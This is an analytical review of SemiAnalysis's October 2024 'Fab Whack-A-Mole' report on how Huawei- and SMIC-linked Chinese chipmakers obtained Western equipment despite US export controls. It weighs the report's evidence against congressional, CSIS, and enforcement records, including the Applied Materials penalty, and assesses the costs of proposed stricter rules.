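# SemiAnalysis's "Fab Whack-A-Mole" report on how Chinese chipmakers got around US export controls

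## What did the report claim, and which rules was it about?

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by Dylan Patel, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros and Sravan Kundojjala, is a report on how Chinese chipmakers obtained Western machinery despite US export controls. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published it on 28 October 2024. Its central claim is that companies tied to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, and to SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, were buying chipmaking equipment through firms and buildings that US rules did not cover. The title refers to the arcade game in which a new mole pops up as soon as the player hits the last one. The report argues that the US government could not succeed by restricting one fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) at a time, because Huawei and its partners could set up a new company next door faster than officials could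 update the rules.

SemiAnalysis describes itself as an independent research firm covering the chip and AI supply chain. It publishes a newsletter, sells data models to institutions and takes on consulting work. Its *Wafer Fab Equipment Model* forecasts sales of chipmaking equipment and tracks Chinese demand separately. The firm offers it to the strategy teams of equipment makers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, to investors in those companies, to chipmakers and to policy analysts. Stricter controls could reduce some of these customers' sales, while others trade on news of the controls, so it is hard to say whether the firm has a commercial interest in stricter or looser rules. In a 2026 profile for The Information, Abram Brown placed Patel somewhere between media, tech and investing.

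### US equipment controls in October 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. One of its main tools is the Entity List, which names organisations that may receive controlled goods only under a licence. BIS added Huawei in May 2019, originally over sales to Iran that breached US sanctions. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the listing disappointed the officials behind it within a year. American chip companies kept selling Huawei chips they made outside the United States. Huawei also used American software to design its own replacements and hired foreign fabs, full of American machines, to make them.

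In May and August 2020 the Commerce Department responded with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. That cut Huawei off from most advanced chips, and its revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021.

BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 on softer terms, refusing licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below (a lower number means a finer, more advanced process). Hardly any machine meets that description. Industry sources told CSIS that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their 14-nanometre equipment for finer processes. According to a Reuters count cited by CSIS, officials approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

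On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration added rules for China as a whole. A narrow set of advanced deposition machines, which lay down thin films of material on the wafer, could no longer go to any Chinese buyer without a licence. For most other equipment BIS wrote an end-use control, a rule that restricts a product according to what the buyer will do with it. An exporter needed a licence, refused by default, if it knew that the machine would help make any of the following:

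- logic chips (processors) at 16 nanometres or below
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND storage chips with 128 layers or more

Sellers also faced a near-total ban if they knew that a fab made chips but not which kind. The administration also barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting advanced Chinese production. Chipmaking machines need a steady supply of parts, software updates and expert maintenance, and the policy's designers hoped that China's most advanced production lines would decay without them.

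The second round came a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) went through the changes in *Wafer Wars*, published by SemiAnalysis the same month. BIS added more machines for etching, deposition and lithography (the printing of circuit patterns) to the country-wide list, mostly to match new Japanese and Dutch lists. It also claimed authority over certain ASML lithography machines if they contained any amount of American content, but only where the buyer used them for advanced nodes, the processes fine enough to fall under the controls. ASML told investors that this affected "a handful of fabs", while China had more than a hundred built or under construction.

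For other foreign-made equipment, the usual test was the de minimis threshold. Under this test, a foreign product falls under US export rules if controlled US-origin content makes up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. A $10 million Japanese machine with $2.4 million of such content is below the threshold, at 24%, but another $200,000 of controlled American parts would put it above. The Foreign Direct Product Rule depends on the technology used in production, not on the value of the parts. Patel and colleagues conflate the two tests when they describe a 0% content threshold as the toughest version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

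To see how these rules combined, suppose an American toolmaker receives orders from two neighbouring buildings in a Chinese city for the same etching machine, a US-built model that is on no country-wide list and could do the same work in either building. In the north building, a chipmaker runs a 7-nanometre line. The toolmaker knows this, so it needs a licence that BIS refuses by default, and American engineers may not install or service the machine there. In the south building, a separately registered company that is not on the Entity List makes 28-nanometre chips for cars. It signs a statement that it will use the machine for 28-nanometre production. The toolmaker checks the statement against what else it knows, finds no contradiction and ships without applying for a licence.

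If the southern company were on the Entity List, the toolmaker would need a licence. If instead a Japanese firm built a comparable machine with 20% American content and sent no American staff, the US list and end-use rules would not stop delivery to either building.

CSIS read the 2022 rules as blocking all American shipments to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two advanced fabs in Shanghai, while allowing its other sites to receive equipment after a signed end-use statement and extra checks by the seller. SemiAnalysis reported that an automated track carried wafers between a restricted SMIC building and an unrestricted building next door.

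Japan and the Netherlands, home to Tokyo Electron and ASML, had adopted only part of the American system. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and by October 2024 both countries had broadly matched the US bans on selling particular machines to anyone in China. Neither had adopted the Entity List or the end-use rules. So a Chinese fab that American toolmakers were barred from supplying could still buy many Japanese and Dutch machines, as long as the machines were not on a national control list and had little enough American content. CSIS had warned in 2023 that the two countries also lacked any equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule or the restriction on US persons, so their companies might be able to sell through foreign subsidiaries.

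### Why a report about fabs begins with AI

Patel and colleagues open with AI because they regard compute, the processing power for training and running AI systems, as the only major input to powerful AI that the United States can keep from spreading. They ask what would happen if China reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, six months or a year before the United States. They say electricity would not hold China back, because its grid has many large substations, now serving aluminium mills, that could power datacentres within six months. American companies, by contrast, were struggling with permits and industrial capacity. The largest AI training clusters at the time had about 100,000 chips, and the largest known Chinese ones were a third of that size. They thought a concentrated Chinese effort could overtake the American clusters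 in less than a year.

"Fab Whack-A-Mole" asserts that compute is the only controllable input to AI, without discussing whether a government could also restrict research ideas, data or the movement of skilled people. Its case for concentrating on equipment is better developed. Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, through intermediaries, and smuggled American chips were also on sale in China. But SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910B. If those numbers are right, domestic production was the larger source of Huawei's chips, and it depended on imported machines.

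### The four theses

"Fab Whack-A-Mole" starts from the claim that existing controls work but need regular updates and stronger enforcement. Its main evidence is that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC: SMIC shipped its 7-nanometre-class process, called N+2, in 2023, and TSMC had reached that stage in 2018. The gap shows how far behind SMIC was, but not how much of the delay the controls caused. TSMC reached 7 nanometres two years before SMIC went on the Entity List, and according to CSIS, SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020. The claim that the controls work is also in some tension with the report's statement that China already had enough imported and domestic chips to build the largest training cluster in the world.

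SemiAnalysis is most concerned about what it calls the Huawei fab network, the chip factories and suppliers that it says Huawei controls or directs, many of them under other names. It estimates that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. "Fab Whack-A-Mole" identifies a weakness in the Entity List, which covers the organisations it names but not every company they control. Huawei was on the list, but many of the firms in the report's chart of its network were not.

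The third thesis is a response to the toolmakers, who were lobbying in Washington for looser rules. Two members of Congress from California, Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla, had written to the Commerce Department that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues reply that the two years under controls were among the best in the industry's history. They concede that the controls impose costs, but describe these as short-term and recoverable.

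SemiAnalysis therefore concludes that the US government should tighten the rules and their enforcement. It says the government should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control what a machine does once it is in the country. That would reverse the logic of the end-use control, which allows the sale to the southern building in the example above because the seller has no reason to doubt the buyer.

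### From "failed" to repairable

SemiAnalysis had judged the controls much more harshly thirteen months earlier. On 12 September 2023, two weeks after Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in the subtitle of *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that US sanctions had failed. They cited the phone, China's continuing imports of billions of dollars of equipment, and its purchases of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that fell just within the limits. They expected a true 5-nanometre chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026.

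Only Patel signed both pieces, and they differ on facts as well as tone. In 2023 he and his colleagues believed that SMIC's yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, was good, and they dismissed a circulating figure of 10% as nonsense. The 2024 piece said yields on advanced chips were "rumored to be poor". Both judgements rested partly on hearsay. Between the two pieces, CSIS's industry sources had put the figure at roughly 50%. The 2024 piece does not explain the change. The second round of controls may account for some of it, although Patel and his colleagues had judged its rules on equipment much less effective than its limits on AI chips.

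The practical advice changed less than the verdict. The 2023 article had also presented the policy as fixable, ending with a long list of further restrictions that it said could halt China's chip industry. It had already alleged that SMIC bought machines for 28-nanometre production and used them for 7-nanometre chips. CSIS quoted that allegation at length and noted that the article had not disclosed specific sources for it. One of CSIS's own industry sources called the illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said that rumours about complete machines were entirely false. CSIS found no proof either way.

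### Earlier accounts of the network

The idea of a hidden Huawei network predated October 2024, and "Fab Whack-A-Mole" credits three earlier sources. Nikkei Asia's *China's chip industry fights to survive* (2022) described Huawei as stealthily building a domestic supply chain. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported on a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group. According to the summary in TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023), the presentation said that Huawei had acquired at least two fabs, was building at least three more and was receiving about $30 billion in state funding. On 16 October 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote to the Commerce Secretary, naming three firms with apparent Huawei ties that were missing from the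 Entity List: Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn.

These accounts overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. The committee's letter cites Bloomberg's article on the trade group's presentation, and Patel and colleagues repeat the $30 billion figure but describe it as funding for a single year. Descriptions of the fabs had also changed. In 2023, Tom's Hardware listed five of them in *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* and expected them to make ordinary memory, sensors and microcontrollers, but no advanced processors. One of the five was PXW, a Shenzhen company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2022. Tom's Hardware described it as a specialist in image sensors and radio chips, whereas Patel and colleagues called it a producer of advanced logic.

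## How did the fabs get the equipment, and how strong is the evidence?

In their title, Patel and colleagues accuse Chinese companies of "evading" US sanctions, and in the text they call the violations "egregious". This wording blurs the distinction between breaking the rules and legally working around them. A toolmaker could lawfully sell most machines to an unlisted company if it did not know they would be used to make advanced chips, and the buyer broke no US rule by sharing an owner with a listed firm or building next door to one.

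US rules also cover what BIS calls in-country transfers, so anyone who moves an American machine from an unlisted fab to a listed one needs a licence. A toolmaker that knows of such a plan when it ships the machine also breaks the rules.

Much of what SemiAnalysis objected to was probably lawful. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, an earlier conversation with SemiAnalysis and the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, one speaker went through the existing restrictions and said none applied to what SMIC and Huawei were doing.

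### Neighbouring buildings

The report's main example is a pair of SMIC fabs joined by an automated track, or wafer bridge. The restricted building worked on advanced logic chips, while the other officially ran only older processes. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps before it becomes chips, so SMIC could send it across the bridge for a single etching step and bring it back without moving any machines.

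Patel and colleagues state as fact that the track exists and treat the two buildings as one fab, but they do not explain how they know what is inside the bridge. They also offer no evidence that wafers for advanced chips have crossed it, and instead ask whether the reader believes that SMIC shares nothing between the buildings. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a chipmaker is unlikely to build a track it does not plan to use. But SMIC could also use such a track to balance the load between two lines making older chips, and a satellite picture cannot show what the track is used for.

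The text also does not name the legal owner of the unrestricted building. This matters because BIS listed at least six SMIC subsidiaries along with the parent company in December 2020, so the owner may have been listed too. Some affiliates stayed off the list. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, which settled an enforcement case in 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials kept shipping products to unlisted SMIC affiliates after that date. The gap in the rules therefore existed, whether or not any equipment crossed the bridge.

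In Shenzhen, a startup called Pengjin High-Tech was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a logic chipmaker that BIS had added to the Entity List in 2022. Pengjin works with gallium nitride, a material for power and radio chips, and was not on the list. It could therefore import every machine needed for 7-nanometre logic except the few restricted for all of China. Satellite pictures show the two sites, but "Fab Whack-A-Mole" only infers that Pengjin would share its machines with PXW. In October 2024 this was still a prediction, because Pengjin had not finished the cleanroom. A list of Pengjin's orders would be much better evidence, since a gallium nitride producer has little use for many of the machines in an advanced logic line, but the report does not provide one.

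The report also points to Pensun's new fab in Shenzhen, which is next to a SMIC site. Pensun is almost certainly the English name of Pengxinxu, one of the three firms in the House committee's letter of October 2024, because *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025), a series from the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, groups Pensun with PXW and the memory startup SwaySure, and the committee groups Pengxinxu with the same two companies. The report gives only the location of the two sites and the difference in their legal status. Closeness alone is weak evidence, since chip fabs often cluster because they need the same power, water and gas.

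Patel and colleagues add that a buyer could take delivery at a warehouse and later move the machine into any fab, but they describe no case of this happening.

### Owners, staff and denials

The best-documented link between the Shenzhen firms is their shared owner. In their 2024 letter, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, an investment company owned by the city government, controlled PXW and SwaySure, and that they believed it also controlled Pengxinxu. Former Huawei executives ran SwaySure, according to the letter. BIS had listed PXW because of the risk that it would pass goods to another listed company, and the lawmakers argued that its sister firms posed the same risk.

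Their evidence of direct dealings with Huawei was weaker. The letter stated that SwaySure worked with Huawei on research and supply chains, but its footnotes for that statement lead to two user-written pages on the Chinese web platform Baidu.

The House Select Committee on the CCP returned to the subject in October 2025 with better records. Its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, followed an eleven-month investigation of five toolmakers. It uses Chinese corporate disclosures to trace PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier to the same group, which is owned by the city of Shenzhen. "Fab Whack-A-Mole" describes the unlisted fabs as "controlled" by Huawei, which the ownership records do not establish. Huawei may well direct them through staff, contracts or the city government, but this is harder to prove from outside.

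A more direct clue links SiCarrier to Huawei. Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities* points out that the corporate registry lists the Shenzhen group as SiCarrier's sole owner, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among the company's aliases. The evidence is weaker for SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao, more than a thousand kilometres from Shenzhen. According to DIGITIMES, a co-founder of SMIC started it. The House investigators say that Huawei at least seriously discussed investing in it.

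Hmaidi (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a brief published by the German think tank MERICS in April 2024, six months before SemiAnalysis's report. MERICS published a study under the same title that August. Hmaidi wrote that Huawei was building or supporting five fabs without using its own name. The Shenzhen group had invested in three chipmakers, a materials and machinery company and a developer of "third-generation" chips. Chinese industry uses that term for materials such as gallium nitride, so she may have meant Pengjin. But she warned that nobody outside knew which company played which role, and she could not tell whether Huawei or SMIC owned the fab that made Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip. She relied partly on Bloomberg. She dated the reported $30 billion of state support to the period since 2021, not to a single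 year.

The Financial Times investigated separately in May 2025, comparing satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, and found three new plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the newspaper's account of its evidence, which also included visits near the sites and accounts from several people familiar with the matter, who described Huawei as the key player behind all three plants. Officially, two of the plants belonged to SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. The reporters believed that Huawei itself ran the third, for 7-nanometre chips.

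This is the strongest independent support for the idea of a hidden network, but it is not wholly separate from SemiAnalysis. Ground News' *Huawei's Shenzhen facilities reveal new push into advanced chipmaking* shows that the Financial Times quoted Patel. The details are also disputed. Sources told DIGITIMES that the plant the newspaper had identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's.

Huawei denies having ties to SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, an Italian summary of the Financial Times report. Industry experts told the newspaper that Huawei supported both with money, staff and technology. TechNode noted in August 2023 that Huawei had not responded to Bloomberg's story about secret fabs. "Fab Whack-A-Mole" contains no reply from Huawei, SMIC, Pengjin, Pensun or any other Chinese company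 it names. Asked about the House letter, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to the US "overstretching the concept of national security", according to The Edge Malaysia (2024), but did not address the firms' ownership.

### Supply from Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea

Patel and colleagues attribute some of the evasion to American toolmakers. Their example is a Lam Research etching chamber that chipmakers need for the latest 2-nanometre transistors. Lam could not export the chamber to China from its American factories. But they say Lam could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian plant to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, if no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. They say Applied Materials and KLA used factories in Singapore in the same way. They identify no actual shipment, and they omit the condition that the chamber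 be a genuinely foreign product, with no more than 25% controlled American content.

Applied Materials got that condition wrong, and the resulting case is the best evidence so far on offshore supply. The company makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In September 2020 BIS told the company it needed a licence to send them to SMIC. Applied Materials applied for licences but feared that SMIC would turn to competitors while it waited. It had already considered moving part of the work to South Korea, and a manager now told staff to go into "hyper drive". Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine and shipped it with nearly all the remaining parts to a Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary finished and tested the machine, then sent it to SMIC.

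Applied Materials' trade-compliance staff reasoned that enough work in Korea would turn the machines into foreign products. BIS answered that this test, called "substantial transformation", comes from customs law and does not exist in the export rules. Because production had begun in the United States and almost all the parts came from there, the machines remained American and the 25% threshold did not apply. BIS counted 54 unlicensed shipments and two attempted ones between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million in total. Applied Materials admitted the conduct. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $252 million in February, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows.

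The order also describes a case of lawful offshore supply. Each implanter's outer enclosure and wafer-loading unit were made in Asia, and the company shipped them to SMIC from Singapore. BIS accepted that its rules did not cover these parts at the time. It has since extended those rules to some foreign-made equipment bound for SMIC, according to the law firm Fenwick's note on the case, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*.

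So a leading toolmaker did move work abroad to keep supplying SMIC. But the case does not support the report's claims about shell companies. The implanters went openly to SMIC subsidiaries on the Entity List, all before the October 2022 rules, and BIS attributed the violations to a misunderstanding of the law.

### CXMT and the 18-nanometre line

CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, did not need a front company or a foreign factory. The 18-nanometre limit in the October 2022 rules referred to half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in the chip's repeating pattern. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's advanced process was within that limit until the 2023 revision changed how half-pitch was calculated, which put the same process just outside it. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

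"Fab Whack-A-Mole" gives neither the formula nor CXMT's measurements, so readers cannot repeat the calculation. It also hints at why the formula changed, noting that toolmakers lobbied and that Applied Materials had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT. This establishes a motive, but the report cites no document or witness connecting the lobbying to the new formula. If its account of the rule is right, sales to CXMT after the change were lawful, and the rule itself was at fault.

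The House investigators later confirmed that Chinese companies making chips beyond the US thresholds were typically on the Entity List, and that CXMT was the major exception. CXMT was among the top 30 Chinese customers of four of the five toolmakers, and a sister company on no US list was among the top 30 of all five. The investigators quote a definition of advanced DRAM that no longer uses half-pitch. It covers chips with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the chip.

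### The $7.3 billion estimate

SemiAnalysis estimated that the network bought $7.3 billion of foreign equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before. That implies about $5.7 billion in 2023, after almost nothing in 2022. By these estimates, the network became the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in two years. It would rank second, behind TSMC, if SMIC and CXMT were included.

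The public text does not explain the method. It cites company reports and SemiAnalysis's own work as sources, but does not list the member firms or split the total by buyer or toolmaker. Patel and colleagues do not say whether they counted orders or deliveries, or whether they included spare parts and servicing. They published in October, so part of the 2024 figure was a forecast. They describe the $7.3 billion as spending on foreign equipment in one place and on equipment in general in another.

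Toolmakers rarely name their Chinese customers in public accounts, so SemiAnalysis presumably had to decide for itself which purchases to count as Huawei's. That decision could change the total a great deal. DIGITIMES counted nine fabs at SiEn, PXW and Pengxinxu in 2025, five of them SiEn's. Anyone who doubts that Huawei directs SiEn would leave out those five, although fabs vary too much in size for the number of fabs to show how much spending that would remove.

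The House investigation offers an independent check, because the five toolmakers gave the committee their sales data. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which were not on the Entity List until December 2024, were each among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024. This confirms that the unlisted firms were substantial buyers of Western machines, which could not be confirmed from satellite pictures.

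The committee did not publish sales to each firm. It did compare sales to companies that were on a US restricted list at the time with sales to companies that were on one by February 2025. The lists included the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Lam's figures changed the most:

| Share of Lam's China revenue | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
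|---|---|---|
| Buyers already on a list at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Buyers on a list by February 2025 | 39% | 59% |
| Difference: buyers that the US listed only later | 10% | 52% |

The bottom row comes to about $0.4 billion in 2023 and $3.3 billion in 2024. The investigators suggested that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted companies to substitutes. The timing fits the whack-a-mole account, but also a simpler one in which new fabs were buying their first machines while older customers could no longer buy. The figures are not enough to establish whether the new buyers passed anything on.

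The same calculation for ASML and Tokyo Electron together gives roughly $4.7 billion in 2024. Adding Lam brings the three toolmakers' revenue from buyers that the United States listed only later to about $8 billion. Including Applied Materials and KLA would raise this total. But it also covers servicing and purchases by companies outside Huawei's network, including CXMT, which the Pentagon listed in January 2025, and the toolmakers' fiscal years do not match. An estimate of $7.3 billion for Huawei's network is therefore plausible, but the committee's data are not enough to confirm it.

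### Sales to fabs already on the list

Listed fabs bought some of their machines directly from foreign toolmakers. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US list, and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million, 56% less than in 2022. PXW, which supposedly benefited from Pengjin's imports, was among the top 30 Chinese customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron, but of none of the American toolmakers. It could buy Dutch and Japanese machines in its own name, so a neighbour would have been most useful to it as a source of American equipment.

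Chinese fabs also nearly tripled their orders for an older ASML lithography machine, the NXT:1980i, between 2023 and 2024. ASML needed a licence to sell it to certain advanced fabs but not to the rest of China. The buyers said it was for older chips, but it can also help make 7-nanometre ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that China could be diverting these machines to advanced production, but it did not document a case. Its investigators did not look for illegal conduct or accuse any toolmaker of it. Each toolmaker told them that it complied with export controls or had sufficient procedures for doing so.

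BIS approved a good deal of equipment for SMIC, but "Fab Whack-A-Mole" does not discuss these approvals. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22; the rest were pending or were returned without a decision. The committee thought it very likely that none of the approved machines were among the most advanced.

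The fabs also had equipment from older purchases. Koc and Hawkins (March 2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium smartphone* that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam to make Huawei's 7-nanometre chip. SMIC did not necessarily get around the controls to obtain them. Between 2016 and 2020 it bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. Most of these needed no licence, and many were still running when BIS settled its case in 2026.

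## Would the proposed remedies slow Chinese AI at a bearable cost?

Patel and colleagues wanted the US government to stop judging Chinese fabs one at a time. Their main recommendations were:

- BIS should expand the Entity List and update it every month, checking maps and satellite pictures for new companies next to restricted ones.
- Officials should treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable and presume that imported equipment is for restricted production until proven otherwise. They should also repeat inspections, because a fab can put a machine to a different use after the first visit.
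- Allies should match US limits on both selling and servicing equipment.
- Washington should consider a de minimis threshold of 0% for equipment going to the Huawei fab network.
- Governments should control critical components more tightly than whole machines. Fewer than 100 parts would qualify, among them precision mask stages and the generators that power plasma etching.

Monthly updates would let BIS respond faster to each workaround but wouldn't prevent new ones. If BIS presumed that any Chinese fab might serve any other, it would have little need for a list of individual fabs.

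"Fab Whack-A-Mole" also overstates the gap in component controls when it calls them "non-existent". Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024), writes that Chinese toolmakers have been unable to buy American subcomponents or expertise legally since October 2022. The remaining gap was mostly in components from other countries. Patel and colleagues' own example is Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns. China is barred from buying these machines, but no rule covered the optics.

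### The 0% threshold

Suppose a Japanese toolmaker wants to sell a Chinese fab on the Entity List a $10 million etching machine with $1 million of controlled American content. That 10% share is below the usual 25% threshold, so the toolmaker needs no US licence unless another rule applies. Under a 0% threshold, it would need a licence to deliver or service the machine, even if the only American part were a single sensor, and BIS could refuse. But a sale to an unlisted fab making older chips would still be legal, unless Washington also presumed that the fab was helping with advanced production.

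Patel and colleagues believe that this threshold would let the United States stop Chinese expansion immediately and cripple or idle existing fabs within six months, but they give no calculation for the six months. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (2024) offers some evidence that advanced lines depend on foreign support. It reports that problems with foreign machines probably slowed SMIC's production of Huawei's Ascend 910B in the summer of 2024, while Washington was pressing toolmakers to limit their help. But Chinese fabs had been stockpiling spare parts as well as machines, so they might last much longer than six months.

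The authors list four drawbacks:

- Allies would resent US limits on their companies, especially the Netherlands, which sees ASML as a crown jewel.
- China's response would be severe, because the policy would destroy much of its chip production in the short and medium term.
- Foreign toolmakers would try to remove American parts, staff and factories from their supply chains. Patel and colleagues think this is practically impossible even in the medium term, and give the Windows operating system as an example of something hard to replace.
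- Toolmakers would lose the operating data that their machines in China send back. The authors are unsure how much this matters, since Chinese law bars the companies from sharing it with foreign parties.

They still conclude that the threshold "must be applied" if AI will transform the world within a decade. But in their closing summary, they only ask the government to consider it for Huawei's network.

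China has since retaliated against US controls by cutting off rare earths and magnets, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to restart the shipments. A harsher rule on equipment could therefore lead Washington to give up some of its controls on AI chips. China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

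Companies were already moving work out of the United States under the 25% threshold. CSIS found that the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times exports of such equipment from US soil in 2016 and 3.1 times by 2024. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were asking suppliers to ship from elsewhere and to keep US citizens out of the supply chain. He concluded that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and few of its benefits. A 0% threshold would make it pointless for an American company to move a factory to Singapore, but it would give Japanese and Dutch toolmakers a new reason to avoid American parts.

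### Would tighter controls ruin the toolmakers?

Lofgren and Padilla (2024) supported targeted controls in their "death spiral" letter, although Patel and colleagues treat it as part of a campaign for looser rules. Lofgren and Padilla wrote that neither they nor the companies they had spoken to wanted to re-enter the Chinese market. They objected to rules that stopped American sales while Japanese and Dutch sales continued. They urged Washington to get its allies to adopt similar controls, using tariffs if necessary, and to pause new unilateral controls until it could show that these would not damage American competitiveness. They thought some companies were already at risk of a death spiral and that another round of unilateral controls could push others into one.

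"Fab Whack-A-Mole" uses Lam Research as an example. According to the report, Lam had a global monopoly on certain etching machines for memory chips until late 2022, when it had to abandon its machines at YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND chips. Tokyo Electron, which worked in the same fab, quickly developed a replacement.

Patel and colleagues call the warning absurd. They say American toolmakers' revenue stayed near its record through a downturn in the chip industry, profit margins widened and research spending did not suffer. They also quote the companies' executives. The head of Applied Materials told investors in 2024 that the company had outgrown the equipment market for five years running, although trade rules had shut it out of more than 10% of the Chinese market. Lam's finance chief said that a Chinese NAND maker, perhaps Lam's largest customer, "went away" in 2023, but by mid-2024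 other business had made up for the loss.

These figures rule out an immediate collapse, but they are much less useful for predicting the effect of tighter controls, because much of the revenue came from purchases that the proposals were meant to stop. Patel and colleagues say China was the main reason margins widened, and write that sales "exploded in anticipation of gaps being closed". CSIS also thinks that Chinese buyers brought their orders forward. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

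The report also notes that toolmakers' shares had beaten an index of chip stocks, but this is weak evidence because share prices also reflect profits from the buying rush. American Affairs argues that toolmakers' long-term health depends on continued research, and that they need access to large markets to pay for it.

A better argument for tighter controls is that demand for chipmaking machines would move elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that his company forecasts sales from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever the fabs are. This is convincing for advanced chips, because if SMIC cannot make a processor, TSMC probably can, and it needs machines to do so. It is less convincing for older chips, because Chinese fabs add capacity with state support, while foreign companies hesitate to build their own for fear of a glut. If Washington presumed that these Chinese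 fabs were restricted, some of their machine orders might disappear instead of moving to other countries.

Chinese buying was still strong in September 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported that many key suppliers were earning well above 40% of their revenue from China. They explained that Japanese toolmakers benefit when Washington announces a rule and Tokyo follows six months later or not at all. Lofgren and Padilla had made essentially the same complaint. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, draws a similar lesson from a European Commission study, which found that US chip exports to China had fallen by 22% to 36% since 2020 and that suppliers in other countries had made up the difference.

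### Do controls help Chinese toolmakers?

Patel and colleagues expect Chinese companies to take over the simpler kinds of equipment whatever Washington does. If the United States banned Lam and Applied Materials from selling machines that etch copper or insulating layers, Tokyo Electron could in theory replace them. The authors think that AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, would win those sales anyway because Beijing subsidises domestic machines and pushes fabs to buy them.

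SemiAnalysis wants Western companies to keep competing to sell simple machines, but it wants governments to act together to restrict those that are harder to make. For example, only Lam and Tokyo Electron make the machines that etch at very low temperatures, which the newest NAND chips require, so a ban on Lam alone would hand the Chinese market to its Japanese rival.

American toolmakers argued that the controls themselves were giving Chinese competitors a massive boost, American Affairs reported. After BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, for instance, the company worked closely with the Chinese toolmaker Naura to replace machines from Lam and Applied Materials. But CSIS dates the start of this effort to 2019, when YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future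 ones after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. American policy did give YMTC a motive to replace American tools, but it did so several years before the rules that SemiAnalysis wanted to tighten.

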